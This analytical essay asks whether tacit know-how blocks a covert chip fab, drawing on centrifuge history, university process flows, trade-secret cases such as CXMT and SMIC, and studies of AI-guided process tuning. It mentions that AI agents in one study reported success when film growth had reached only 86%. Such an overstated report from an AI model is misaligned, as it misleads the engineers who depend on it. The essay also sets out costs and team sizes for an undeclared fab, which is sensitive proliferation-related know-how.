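R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, has made a similar argument about gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate out the kind of uranium that weapons need. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that information spreads and manufacturing tools improve, so a technology that was once difficult should come within reach of ordinary countries. He thinks this has already happened with the basic centrifuge of the 1960s, which nearly all states could now build without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. MIT News reports his finding that today's policies would not have stopped past programmes.

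*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes his estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to supply one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

Kemp concludes that governments should worry less about supply and more about why countries want weapons. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins admires the article but notes that American specialists have been divided since 1945 over whether to control supply or reduce demand, and doubts that one article will settle the question.

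Iraq's failure to get a bomb after years of buying equipment is a problem for Kemp's argument, and so are Dennis's doubts about Libya. Libya is less of a problem because it was trying to buy a finished capability, and Kemp's argument is about countries that develop their own. His history supports only half of the view about fabs, since it suggests that a team can learn a manufacturing technology from a modest base, but not that buying the machines is a substitute for having the team.

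Two further differences make it harder to generalize from centrifuges to chips. A centrifuge plant contains many copies of one machine, so a team that gets one of them running well has learned much of what it needs to know. A fab sends each wafer through dozens of different kinds of machine, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the wafer. The builders Kemp describes can also make their own machines from uncontrolled materials. Hardly anyone could build a production lithography machine that way, so a secret fab would have to buy one.

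### Chips made by students

University laboratories come closest to showing what a published chip process can do. They publish their process flows, sometimes in great detail, and let beginners run them.

The Stanford flow dates from 1994 and uses six photomasks for the transistors and wiring, plus one lithography step to print the alignment marks. Students complete it on 100 mm wafers in six weekly lab sessions, with preparation in between. Shulaker and Park, in *A quick turnaround device process*, count its main operations as seven lithography layers, four rounds of ion-beam doping, four depositions, four furnace steps and one etch for the electrical contacts. That makes 20, excluding cleaning and inspection.

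Berkeley has taught and researched chip fabrication since 1961 (Voros, 2014, *The UC Berkeley IC Lab*). Its Microfabrication Laboratory has kept a baseline, a standard CMOS process that it runs to check its equipment. *Electrical Testing of a CMOS Baseline Process* (Rodriguez, 1994) describes a version that the laboratory planned to run every month, with features of 2 micrometres (2,000 nm) on four-inch wafers. Rodriguez also describes a test chip for finding faults in the process. It contains long metal lines and interlocking combs that show, through a simple electrical measurement, whether a line has broken or touched its neighbour and roughly where. A newcomer could copy both the process and the test chip. Berkeley undergraduates make simpler chips in a nine-stage flow, and in one group's write-up, *nmos fabrication*, most measured dimensions came within 10% of the target.

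The Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) ran a small chip factory. It started about one batch of wafers a week and paid students to operate the machines, according to *A student-run IC factory at RIT* (Gardner, Conners and colleagues, 1989). *Design and manufacture of a 2K transistor p-well CMOS gate array* (Fuller and Kraaijenvanger, 1995) describes a 2,000-transistor chip designed for teaching at RIT. Fifth-year students carried out the first eight levels of its eleven-level process. *HackerFab the opensource semiconductor fab* (Hacker Fab, 2023) describes a smaller student laboratory that cost $70,000 and takes about ten hours to make a transistor.

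Short process flows explain much of this success, because a student process can tolerate a beginner's mediocre steps, which would ruin a modern one. If each of 20 operations works on 99% of dies, 82% survive to the end. At 95% per operation, which is far too low for a commercial fab, 36% still survive. Over 200 steps, the same 95% would leave about one working die in 28,000.

University laboratories also need less skill because they choose forgiving methods and work well within the limits of their equipment. Stanford cleans its wafers with mixtures that work over a wide range of conditions, while commercial fabs have cut many cleaning steps to save time and water. Its lithography machine can print features as small as 350 nm, and according to the handout, the photoresist tolerates a broad range of settings at the feature sizes the course uses.

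### What the document leaves to the laboratory

People using these flows have always had other help. Students at Stanford and Berkeley work in laboratories where permanent staff keep the machines running and answer questions. At Berkeley, teaching assistants grew the first oxide layer for the undergraduates. The Stanford handout tells even experienced users to have another experienced person review a new flow, and invites them to consult the staff.

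The handout's change log shows what the staff contribute. In 1999 the course's instructors lowered the energy of one doping step from 200 to 180 keV because the machine was unreliable at the higher setting. Other entries record a changed etch, a thicker metal layer and a new cleaning method. In 2007 the staff moved the whole flow to a different lithography machine and rewrote the document to suit. A reader elsewhere would have different machines with different weaknesses, and would have to make similar changes without help from the staff who made these.

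The handout's instructions are more useful to other laboratories for some steps than for others. For furnace steps it gives temperatures, times and gas flows, which another laboratory could enter into its own furnace. Resist stripping is listed as "program 013" on a particular machine, which means nothing elsewhere. One wet etch takes between 400 and 600 seconds, and students have to watch the back of the wafer to see when the oxide has gone. The handout warns that a different photoresist or procedure could change the result.

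That last example also supports the view, because watching the back of the wafer is a typical craftsman's trick and Stanford has written it down, along with the film colours to look for and common beginners' mistakes. Much of what looks like tacit knowledge in a fab may be of Collins's relational kind, and teaching gives people a reason to write it down. Some of it is harder to write down. The handout gives a rule of thumb for how many wafers to check under the microscope, but calls the decision a matter of experience and personal judgement.

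Berkeley planned to repeat an unchanged flow every month because machines drift and other users of the shared laboratory bring in their own recipes. This suggests that a laboratory also needs to keep checking its process, even when it has a correct document. A newcomer can't learn from the published flow what has drifted this month, though Rodriguez's test structures would help them find out.

A fair test of this view would be for a group with no connection to Stanford or Berkeley to follow one of their documents on its own machines and publish the results. The accounts from Stanford, Berkeley and Rochester describe an easier case, in which a laboratory runs its own process. They show that beginners can make working transistors by following written instructions when experienced people are nearby. It is still unknown whether the instructions would be enough without those people, and Intel's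 practice of copying whole production lines suggests that the industry would not rely on instructions alone.

### The nodes at which the view holds

The view is strongest at feature sizes of about 1 micrometre and above. Students have run processes at this scale for decades, the processes have few steps, and the literature covers both the recipes and the tests. A team with no experience would still probably need months of trial and error, and it would need working machines and someone to maintain them.

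Published knowledge and bought equipment are plausibly enough to make chips down to roughly 500 nm. According to Fuller's *Notes on RIT CMOS Processes, Testing and Design* (2014), Rochester then supported two processes, with minimum gate lengths of 1,000 nm and 500 nm. (The gate is the part of a transistor that switches it.) The laboratory made its ordinary circuits with the 1,000 nm process and used the 500 nm process for test structures and for developing new processes, which suggests that even experienced university staff find complete circuits harder to make at the smaller size.

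From there to about 100 nm, the case rests mainly on the equipment. Companies ran these nodes in volume and their old machines come up for sale, so a buyer might get much of the know-how with them. The public documents are less detailed. The *SG13G2 Process Specification* describes a 130 nm process in only 26 pages, some of which cover how to measure the finished transistors, while Stanford's description of a flow with just six device masks takes 47. The most useful missing document would be a complete set of recipes from a working 130 nm line, which the line's owner has good reason to keep private.

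There is little to support the view that published knowledge and bought equipment are enough below 100 nm. Process flows at that scale have many hundreds of steps with narrow tolerances, and firms with thousands of experienced engineers have struggled to make new nodes work.

The chips that policymakers worry about are among the hardest to make. Intel's 486 processor of 1989, made at 1 micrometre, had 1.2 million transistors, and Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor from 2022, has 80 billion. Shulaker and Park set a target yield of more than 99.9999% for their redesign of the Stanford flow, which presumably means the share of individual transistors that work. At exactly that rate, a 2,000-transistor chip like Rochester's would work 99.8% of the time and a 486 about 30% of the time, while each H100 die would have about 80,000 dead transistors. Designers build in spare circuits to cover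 some failures, but a fab making H100s would still need a transistor failure rate thousands of times lower than the Stanford target allows.

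## The case that hired engineers bring the know-how with them

A secret fab that wants features smaller than 100 nm could hire people who already make them. The argument for a lasting barrier doesn't rule this out. If tacit knowledge passes between people who work side by side, as MacKenzie and Spinardi found among weapons designers, it also moves when one of those people takes a job elsewhere. The fab may need only a few months to recruit someone with a skill that takes ten years to learn. It could then pay to get past the know-how barrier, probably for little compared with the cost of the machines.

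Five cases have enough evidence to compare. The useful facts about each are how many people moved, what documents went with them, what equipment and staff the receiver already had, and how long it took to reach a workable yield. Companies rarely publish yields, so the start of volume production often has to serve as a proxy for when the yield became workable. In two of the cases, much of the evidence comes from lawsuits, which contain more allegations than findings.

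### Bell Labs teaches its licensees

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. In April 1952 it gave a nine-day course on making transistors to engineers from about 40 companies that had each paid $25,000 for a licence. The engineers toured the Pennsylvania factory where AT&T's manufacturing arm made the devices. Bell Labs wrote up the course material in two volumes, which engineers nicknamed Ma Bell's cookbook.

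Hardly anyone changed employer, but Gordon Teal, Bell's specialist in growing pure crystals, joined Texas Instruments at the start of 1953, when it mainly made oil-prospecting equipment. The company's transistors went into a pocket radio in late 1954.

The Tokyo firm that became Sony hired nobody from Bell. It had Bell's transistor cookbook and an engineer, Kazuo Iwama, who toured American plants in 1954 and sent home long letters about what he saw. By Sony's account, its team had a working transistor before he returned, and the company went ahead with a radio when only about 5% of its transistors were usable. The radio went on sale in August 1955.

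A book and a few weeks of visits were therefore enough for a small company to start production in about two years. But Sony could tolerate a 5% yield only because it used transistors one at a time, so it could test each one and throw away the failures. On a chip, all the transistors have to work together. If each had a 5% chance of working, a circuit of ten would fail nearly every time. The 1952 course shows how quickly know-how can spread when the product is simple, but it is weak evidence about a process of several hundred steps.

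### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

Liang Mong-song spent nearly 20 years at TSMC, according to AppleInsider's *Former TSMC engineer gave secret process technology to Samsung, court rules*. He was one of the main developers of its FinFET process, in which the transistor's channel stands up from the silicon like a fin so that the gate controls it from three sides. He left in 2009 after missing a promotion and joined Samsung's chip division in July 2011, according to PhoneArena's *Court rules that Samsung stole trade secrets from TSMC*. About three and a half years later, Samsung was producing 14 nm FinFET chips in volume, ahead of TSMC's 16 nm version. CDRinfo reports that TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, conceded in January 2015 that his company would lose out in FinFET chips that year.

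TSMC sued Liang, and Taiwan's Supreme Court gave a final ruling in August 2015. According to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), the court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year, from disclosing TSMC's secrets, and from passing on information about TSMC's research staff that Samsung could use to recruit them. Liang was the defendant, and the court spokesman quoted in CIO's *TSMC wins case in trade secret battle with Samsung* described only restrictions on what he could do next, although some headlines said the court had found Samsung guilty of theft.

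The technical evidence came from a report by outside experts who compared the two companies' chips, as described in CommonWealth Magazine, a Taiwanese business monthly. The silicon-germanium regions in Samsung's 28 nm transistors were diamond-shaped like TSMC's, while those of IBM, Samsung's development partner, were U-shaped. The experts thought Samsung's 14 nm and TSMC's 16 nm chips would be so alike that structural analysis might not reveal who had made them. This suggests that technical information passed from TSMC to Samsung, though not how much of it Liang carried. Samsung could have learned the shape by cutting open TSMC's chips, as chip makers routinely do with rivals' products, but not how to produce it reliably. Samsung also had thousands of engineers and some of the best-equipped fabs in the world, so nobody can say how it would have done without Liang.

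His next move is a little more informative because the company he joined was weaker. In 2017 he went to SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker. Lien and Shen, in *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?*, expected him to help it start making FinFETs. SMIC began volume production at 14 nm in late 2019, about two years after he arrived. In a resignation letter that leaked in December 2020, Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had taken the company from 28 nm to 7 nm in about three years, and that the same work had taken others ten or more. He was arguing his own case in a boardroom dispute, and he ended up staying. He also had existing work to build on, because SMIC was already producing at 28 nm and had started a 14 nm programme with outside partners in 2015.

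SMIC had also drawn on TSMC before. TSMC's 2006 complaint, summarised in LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*, accused SMIC of copying documents for processes of 0.13 micrometres and below, including their typing errors. The companies settled in 2009.

One person cannot memorise the settings of a thousand steps. A research head like Liang can instead bring judgement about which of several routes will work and which experiments to skip, which is most useful to an organisation with thousands of people to run the remaining experiments. His hiring has not removed SMIC's other limits. Export controls deny it the most advanced lithography machines, and press reports in early 2025 put the yield of the large Huawei AI processors it makes at about 40%.

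### CXMT and the handwritten pages

Of the five, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) comes closest to having started from nothing. It began in Hefei, China, in 2016 with no fab and no process for making DRAM, the main working memory of computers. It is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with three fabs and 9.5% of global DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*.

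South Korean prosecutors say much of its process came from Samsung. Their account centres on Samsung's process recipe plan for 18 nm DRAM, which lists the equipment, order and conditions for each of roughly 600 steps. Investigators say a departing Samsung engineer surnamed Park copied it by hand onto 12 pages of notes in September 2016. According to a wire report carried by 96.3 Jack FM, the notes covered equipment specifications, the sequence of steps and ways to improve yield.

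The prosecutors also cite a planning document called Project Hefei, described in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*. CXMT was to obtain the recipe plan by September 2016, hire key engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and start 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018. In August 2016, before it had the recipe plan, CXMT tried to work out an 18 nm process from what the people it had hired collectively remembered.

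That attempt is the most useful evidence in the case, because it separates what people know from the documents they bring. A former Samsung manager surnamed Jeon, who handled equipment spending at CXMT, told an appeal court in September 2026 that CXMT's first recipe plan was far from complete, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung manager's apology for leaking tech to CXMT highlights tragedy*. After Park joined, he said, the plan came together quickly, at 615 steps, and the sequence barely changed afterwards. In 2018 CXMT ordered 1.5 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) of equipment in one go. Jeon argued that no company would do that without a recipe plan certain to succeed, and said this convinced him that the plan was Samsung's.

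Jeon had a personal interest in the account he gave, since he denied everything at his first trial and confessed while appealing against his sentence. He was also not a process engineer, so his certainty about the plan's origin rests on how CXMT spent its money. Most of the other defendants, however, say they did not know of any stolen plan, and that former Samsung engineers developed the process by pooling their experience and memories.

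The courts have settled part of this:

- Jeon is guilty of leaking and using Samsung's 18 nm technology. The Seoul High Court confirmed this on 22 October 2026 and cut his sentence from seven years to five, partly because he had testified in a related case, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*.
- Kim, who led CXMT's first development team, received six years and four months in April 2026. The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak* traces his route there through two earlier sentences and a retrial that the Supreme Court ordered. The sentence is now final.
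- Park has not stood trial. He is the subject of an Interpol notice, and reports that summer had named Jeon as the man who copied the plan.
- Yang, who led the second development team, and several of his team leaders are still on trial.

Prosecutors indicted ten people and no companies. By the summer of 2026, Samsung had not announced any action against CXMT, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Are Samsung, CXMT headed for an international legal showdown over chip secrets?*. The figures on how much was copied come from the prosecution. VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* repeats a 98.2% match between the two companies' materials, which is hard to interpret without knowing what the investigators counted.

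Both sides agree that hired people mattered, but they disagree about whether memory was enough. A simple calculation supports the prosecution's view that it was not. If a group of veterans could together recall 95% of 615 steps correctly, about 31 steps would still be wrong, and the team would have to find them one by one among faults that hide each other. At 99%, about six steps would still be wrong. A written list would remove most of these errors at once.

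The list would not have been enough without the people either. Twelve pages for some 600 steps is about 50 steps a page, or one line each. A line has room for the machine, the film and its thickness, but not for the dozens of settings in a full recipe. Someone had to expand the notes and adapt them to the machines CXMT could buy, and DIGITIMES reports that the second development team tested and validated the technology. Much of what Samsung lost was explicit knowledge that it kept secret, which engineers with tacit knowledge could turn into a process.

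CXMT had other sources too, and its preferred account starts with Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) report in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT licensed a large set of Qimonda patents in 2019, and that CXMT's leaders once claimed to have about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. CXMT also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years in senior development posts at Qimonda and its parent companies. Wang and colleagues credit him with knowing which of Qimonda's design choices to keep and how to move a memory cell from the laboratory into volume production. They do not document particular decisions he made, but the role they describe is much like Liang's.

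It is unclear how many Koreans joined CXMT. Wang and colleagues mention reports of dozens, while TrendForce cites a Korean newspaper's claim that 35% of CXMT's engineers were South Korean. Both could be true only if CXMT had at most a few hundred engineers, which is implausible for a company of its size.

CXMT started volume production in 2019 with a coarser process. Even with hired engineers, documents and state money, it did not reach 18 nm until 2023, seven years after Park allegedly copied the plan. Samsung's own development had taken about five years. The comparison is unfair to CXMT, which also had to build a fab and a workforce. But the notes evidently did not cut the work to two years, and the schedule in Project Hefei was far too optimistic.

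### IBM's 2 nm process at Rapidus

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with backing from eight large firms and then the government, is trying to go straight to 2 nm. It bought its process legally from IBM under a December 2022 agreement and sent about 150 engineers to work at IBM's research site in Albany, New York. As in 1952, the recipients went to where the technology was developed, but the Rapidus engineers stayed for months or years and had full access to the documents.

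Rapidus's fab in Hokkaido was new and had no experienced workforce. The company started a pilot line there in April 2025 and announced working 2 nm transistors that July, just over two and a half years after its agreement with IBM. This was quick, but a working chip is much harder to make than a working transistor, and Rapidus has not published a yield. It raised more than ¥260 billion from the government and private investors in February 2026 and plans volume production in 2027.

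Rapidus's case differs from the others because the seller, IBM, had never made 2 nm chips in volume. IBM showed a 2 nm test chip in 2021, but it had handed over its factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015. Rapidus can learn from IBM how to build the transistors and why each step is there, but nobody at IBM could show it how to run this process at a good yield month after month. If Rapidus struggles in 2027, the likely reason is that IBM had only part of the know-how Rapidus needed.

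### TSMC's fab in Arizona

TSMC was well placed to transfer its process to its first fab in Arizona. It owned the process, knew which machines to buy and could move its own staff. By mid-2024 the site had about 2,200 employees, and press reports said roughly half had come from Taiwan. TSMC had also sent several hundred American recruits to Taiwan to train for a year or more.

In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American business reportedly said that the share of usable chips in early production at the Arizona fab was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Volume production at 4 nm began in the last quarter of that year, and in January 2026 TSMC said it would soon install machines in a second fab there. This is strong evidence that a complete team with complete documents can reproduce a process on another continent.

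Even so, the first fab opened about a year late. TSMC blamed a shortage of workers skilled in installing chip-plant equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. The process engineers' know-how was available, but work was held up by a lack of pipefitters and electricians who understood ultra-clean gas lines. Anyone planning to staff a fab by recruiting process engineers could easily overlook these trades.

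### What the five cases have in common

| Transfer | People who moved | Documents | What the receiver had already | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs to its licensees, 1952 | Hardly any; engineers visited for days or weeks | Two-volume manual | Electronics factories, some small | 2–3 years to products on sale |
| TSMC to Samsung, 2011 | One research head; others unclear | None proven in public | Leading-edge fabs, thousands of engineers | About 3.5 years to 14 nm production |
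| TSMC and Samsung to SMIC, 2017 | The same research head; others unclear | None proven for this move | Working 28 nm fabs, a 14 nm programme | About 2 years to 14 nm production |
| Samsung to CXMT, 2016 | Dozens, by most reports | 12 handwritten pages (prosecution); Qimonda files | State money, no fab | 3 years to first memory, 7 to 18 nm |
| IBM to Rapidus, 2022 | About 150 trained at IBM | Full licensed process | State money, no fab | About 2.5 years to first transistors; yield unknown |
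| TSMC to Arizona, 2021 | About 1,000 from Taiwan | Everything | New fab with the owner's choice of machines | About 3.5 years from groundbreaking, at a yield like Taiwan's |

Every company that received know-how and built a new fab for a modern process had detailed documents as well as experienced people. Liang's two moves are the only cases where no transfer of documents has been proven, and both companies he joined were already running fabs one or two nodes behind their target. Such a company has most of its process flow written down and needs help with the changes. A secret fab would be a new fab, so on this evidence hiring engineers would not be enough unless some of them brought notes.

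Six transfers are too few to prove a rule. The sample is also skewed toward cases with documents, such as photographs on a server, because prosecutors can find these more easily than they can show what an engineer remembered. Companies that built a process purely from their recruits' memories might never have come to court. The defendants in Seoul say CXMT built its process this way, and verdicts in the trials of Yang's group would help settle whether it did.

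Even the transfers that went well took years. Receivers with fabs already running needed two to four years to reach production, and CXMT needed seven for the process it is accused of copying. These times are similar to the four to nine years that countries needed to reach a first nuclear test. Hiring seems to have saved the receivers some dead ends and made success more likely, but it didn't make the work quick.

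Hired engineers bring knowledge of the processes they have worked on, which also goes out of date as new products require new learning. Many Korean engineers who joined Chinese chip makers lost their positions within three or four years, once the technology had been transferred and the factories were set up, industry officials told Korea JoongAng Daily. CXMT has kept developing new products, so its local staff have evidently learned a good deal. The company says it has completed engineering samples on a new kind of memory cell that no competitor yet sells, and that it spent 11 billion yuan on research in the first nine months of 2026, according to *CXMT completes engineering sample validation for sixth-generation DRAM technology platform* in the state-linked newspaper Global Times. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that no Chinese company can make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI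 processors need, in volume.

### Newcomers that hired experts and failed

Successful transfers get more attention than failed ones. China's chip boom produced several companies that recruited well and never reached volume production.

Wuhan Hongxin, founded in 2017, planned to make 14 nm and then 7 nm chips. It hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, as chief executive, along with dozens of other TSMC veterans, and it bought an advanced lithography machine. The money ran out, the local government took over the company in 2020, and it closed the following year without making a commercial chip.

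Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory maker, developed its process with the Taiwanese company UMC, which had hired engineers from the American firm Micron. American prosecutors alleged that one of them had brought hundreds of Micron's files with him. UMC pleaded guilty to a trade-secret charge in 2020, and a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. But the United States had already cut Jinhua off from American suppliers in October 2018. The suppliers' engineers left the site, and the fab's machines stood largely idle.

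Choi Jinseog, a former Samsung executive, was involved in two more failures. The Straits Times reports that prosecutors accused him in 2023 of stealing blueprints to copy an entire Samsung plant in China, which he denied. They said he had recruited some 200 people from the Korean chip industry, but the project collapsed when its main investor withdrew. Choi then led a memory company in Chengdu. Police alleged in 2024 that it had used stolen Samsung technology to make working test chips in April 2022, only months after finishing its fab. It never sold them in volume.

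None of these companies is known to have failed for lack of know-how. Wuhan Hongxin and Choi's first project lacked money, and Jinhua lost its suppliers. This fits the idea that know-how is one of the easier things to buy, but it is weak evidence, since most of the projects ended before anyone could see whether the recruits would have reached a good yield. Chengdu is the exception, and the most worrying case for people who rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. If the police account is right, a new company went from an empty building to working test chips within months because it had both the people and the documents. By then it had only a few working dies and was still far from a stable yield.

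### How small the team could be

The firms that hired the engineers in the modern cases were all large or soon became large. They operated openly, bought their machines from the usual suppliers and could advertise for staff. Their success shows that a fab can acquire know-how by hiring, but leaves open whether a few dozen people in an undeclared building could use it.

Hired engineers might bring the know-how with them, one reason being that a few people often held the essential knowledge, and in Liang's case it was one man. The group now on trial with Yang includes team leaders for eight main types of process, which suggests that a dozen well-chosen people could cover most of a process flow if one of them were an expert in process integration. Park's role suggests that the integration expert matters most.

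Recruiting them would not cost much either. CXMT offered Korean engineers at least double their previous after-tax pay, and reportedly guaranteed some of them up to 3 billion won, about $2.2 million. Hiring a dozen people at 3 billion won each would cost 36 billion won, a little over 2% of the 1.6 trillion won that Samsung spent on developing the process.

But those dozen people directed others. Liang's 2,000 engineers ran the experiments, and CXMT's local staff maintained the machines and measured the wafers. The amount of this work depends only partly on how many chips a fab makes. A fab that starts 100 wafers a month needs far fewer operators than one that starts 10,000, but it needs nearly the same range of machines and people who can repair each one. It also has to track down the same number of interacting faults, with fewer wafers to learn from.

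Equipment suppliers do part of this work in an ordinary fab, and Jinhua's project stalled when they left. A secret fab would also have to hire people with those skills, from a pool that is smaller and easier to watch. The closest example is a reported Chinese project in Shenzhen to build an advanced lithography machine with former engineers of the Dutch manufacturer ASML, and even that appears to be a large state programme.

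Research centres are the closest public example of advanced chip making at low volume. IBM's site in Albany and imec in Belgium both process wafers at the newest nodes without selling chips in quantity. They have thousands of staff and visiting engineers and close support from equipment makers, and they don't need a profitable yield. University laboratories manage with a handful of people because their processes have only a few dozen steps. The relevant case for a secret fab is a small team running a process of several hundred steps, and no public example of this is known.

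## The case that AI assistance removes the barrier

A secret fab that hired a dozen experts would still have too few people to run its experiments, trace its faults and keep its machines tuned. The newest challenge to the know-how barrier is the claim that AI can do much of this work, and perhaps the experts' work too.

The argument is that much of a fab's know-how is tacit only because nobody there has written it down. Developers train language models on papers, textbooks, patents and manuals, so a model can combine hints from more sources than any one engineer would have read. Where no written source exists, the fab can find the answer by experiment, and AI can choose the experiments well enough to keep the number of wafers affordable. On this view, a secret fab can do without a veteran's judgement because AI gives it a cheap way to reach the same recipe without recruiting anyone.

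Engineers have published similar claims about ordinary chip making. In *AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery*, Wong (2026) makes one of the boldest, that a machine built with minimal domain expertise can perform as well as a device engineer on a specific task. Wong compares machine-learning methods to people, from a kindergartner up to a graduate engineer, and puts models that combine language and images at the top, as "a team of experts", though that top level is a vision of the future. Extending such claims to a secret fab requires a further inference, because a fab needs every task done well at the same time.

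AI might take over at least five of an experienced process engineer's tasks: assembling scattered literature into a process flow, choosing the next experiment, writing simulations, writing code that controls machines, and diagnosing faults from images and machine logs. The evidence that AI can do these tasks is strongest for choosing experiments.

### Engineers against algorithms

The study usually cited predates today's language models. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) at the equipment maker Lam Research turned the development of one process step into a game. Players had to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide by setting 11 controls, such as pressure, gas flows and power. A simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, plus another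 $1,000 for each batch, and the player who met the target at the lowest cost won. A recipe picked at random had about a 1 in 33,000 chance of success.

Six engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one, along with three people with no relevant background. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best senior engineer met the target for $105,000. The engineers improved quickly at first, then struggled to get all six measurements on target at once.

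Their opponents were three versions of Bayesian optimisation, a method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial. These algorithms started with no knowledge of etching. They beat the best engineer in only 13 of 300 attempts, and one run that the researchers let continue past the spending limit needed $739,000. The algorithms did much better when they took over partway, and the median cost fell to $52,000 when the best engineer made the early choices and the best algorithm the later ones. If the algorithm took over too early, it lacked guidance, and if it took over too late, the engineer had already spent money on poor guesses near the target.

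Kanarik and colleagues conclude that human expertise will remain essential for the foreseeable future, but their results are less reassuring about secret fabs. The algorithm reached the target without human help after nearly 400 trials, and a government might care less than a company about the expense. If a process flow had 200 steps as hard as this one, at $739,000 each, the total would be about $150 million, roughly an eighth of what Samsung spent on its 18 nm memory process.

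That estimate rests on a single run. A more serious weakness is that the researchers gave every player the target. In a new process, somebody has to decide what each hole should look like so that the next hundred steps will work. The game left out this work, which is called process integration. The simulator was also only a rough guide to real etching. The abstract of a talk at MRS (2024), a materials research conference, describes the virtual environment as "not precisely predictive".

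### Models that start with some knowledge

Kanarik and colleagues thought the algorithms lost because they wasted trials exploring without knowledge of the field, and suggested building that knowledge into them. A language model is one way to do this.

*Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested whether AI agents could tune atomic layer deposition, which grows a very thin film by exposing the wafer to two gases in turn. Each reaction stops by itself once it has covered the surface, so the engineer has to find the shortest doses that give full coverage. Yanguas-Gil connected two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and GPT-5, to a simulated reactor and gave them a short explanation of the technique but no data on the process. Across five processes and 200 runs, the agents reported success in all but one run. They needed an average of 5 to 26 experiments,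 depending on the process and the starting point.

Some of these reports were too favorable. On a process with two slow reactions, the GPT-5 agents that started from short doses stopped at an average of 86% of full growth, while those that started from longer doses reached 99%. Runs with identical inputs also ended at different doses. Yanguas-Gil judged the models' reasoning sound, but found that their earlier choices sometimes misled them. A team without experience might accept the 86% result and carry an uneven film into the next step, but it could easily catch the error by doubling the dose and checking whether the film grew thicker.

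Lithography is a harder test. Small features print with rounded corners and displaced edges, so engineers compensate by distorting the shapes on the photomask, a technique called optical proximity correction. The recipe for the correction software begins with a few dozen lines of general settings and can grow to tens of thousands as engineers add a local rule for each pattern that prints badly. A new rule can disrupt earlier ones. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *VPEvolve* that the reasons for past changes stay scattered across engineers, code and logs. In Collins's terms, these reasons are relational tacit knowledge.

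Their system, VPEvolve, gives a language model the process manuals, tools for analysing a chip layout, and the ability to edit the recipe. After each trial the model records what it changed, what happened, and when the lesson seems to apply, and it consults these notes before the next trial. The researchers tested it on 20 small patches of layout, ten from the layer that forms transistor gates and ten from the first metal wiring layer, with ten trials per patch. They scored each recipe by its worst error, the furthest any printed edge landed from its intended place.

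| Method | Average worst error, gate layer (nm) | Average worst error, metal layer (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 | 22.1 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Best rival language-model system | 16.5 | 17.8 |
| VPEvolve | 5.4 | 15.7 |

The notes account for part of the gain, since a version with its notes frozen ended at 8.1 nm on the gate layer. The researchers ran the underlying model, Qwen3.6-27B, on four GPUs, so a secret fab could run such a system on site.

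But all the printing was simulated. The layouts came from FreePDK45, a free 45 nm design kit from a university, and the commercial lithography software used a fixed model of how the wafer would print. A real fab has to fit such a model to measurements of its own test wafers, which takes the kind of work the system is supposed to replace. On the metal layer, the worst edge was still out of place by about a third of the node's nominal size. Li and colleagues ran each case only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary from run to run.

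### Knowledge, simulations and machine code

A model needs to know the field before it can assemble a process flow from the literature. *Micius-Flash* (Micius Team, 2026) describes an open model for chip engineering, trained using standards, reference works, code and more than 500 work scenarios that experts had checked for realism. The model scored 49.7% on the team's own test of semiconductor knowledge and reasoning, against 42.5% for a general model of the same size. It scored 62.4% on multi-step tasks with software tools, 17.2 points above the general model, and averaged 64.2% on 12 tests of code for describing circuits, a lead of 15 points.

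Specialised training evidently helps, but most of these tests concern chip design, which many companies do without owning a fab. The work scenarios cover device research, simulation and design, but not running a production line. Exam scores also don't directly show how many process steps a model would get right, and even if they did, they would be far too low for a flow of several hundred steps.

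Simulations let engineers test a change before they use wafers on it. *A Generalizable Framework for Building Executable Domain-Specific LLMs under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes TcadGPT, a small language model that writes input scripts for simulation software. Companies keep real scripts confidential because they reveal the process used, so the researchers trained the model on 1.5 million questions and answers generated from user guides, textbooks and training material. TcadGPT answered 85.6% of 264 expert-written questions correctly, well ahead of GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models. In a separate test of 20 tasks, 80% of its scripts passed the simulator's syntax check.

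Public documents were therefore enough for a model to learn the software's language. The test is weak evidence that the model learned the physics, because a script can run without errors and still describe a transistor the fab cannot make. The scripts also specified a transistor's structure, but a process engineer needs to know which steps would produce it.

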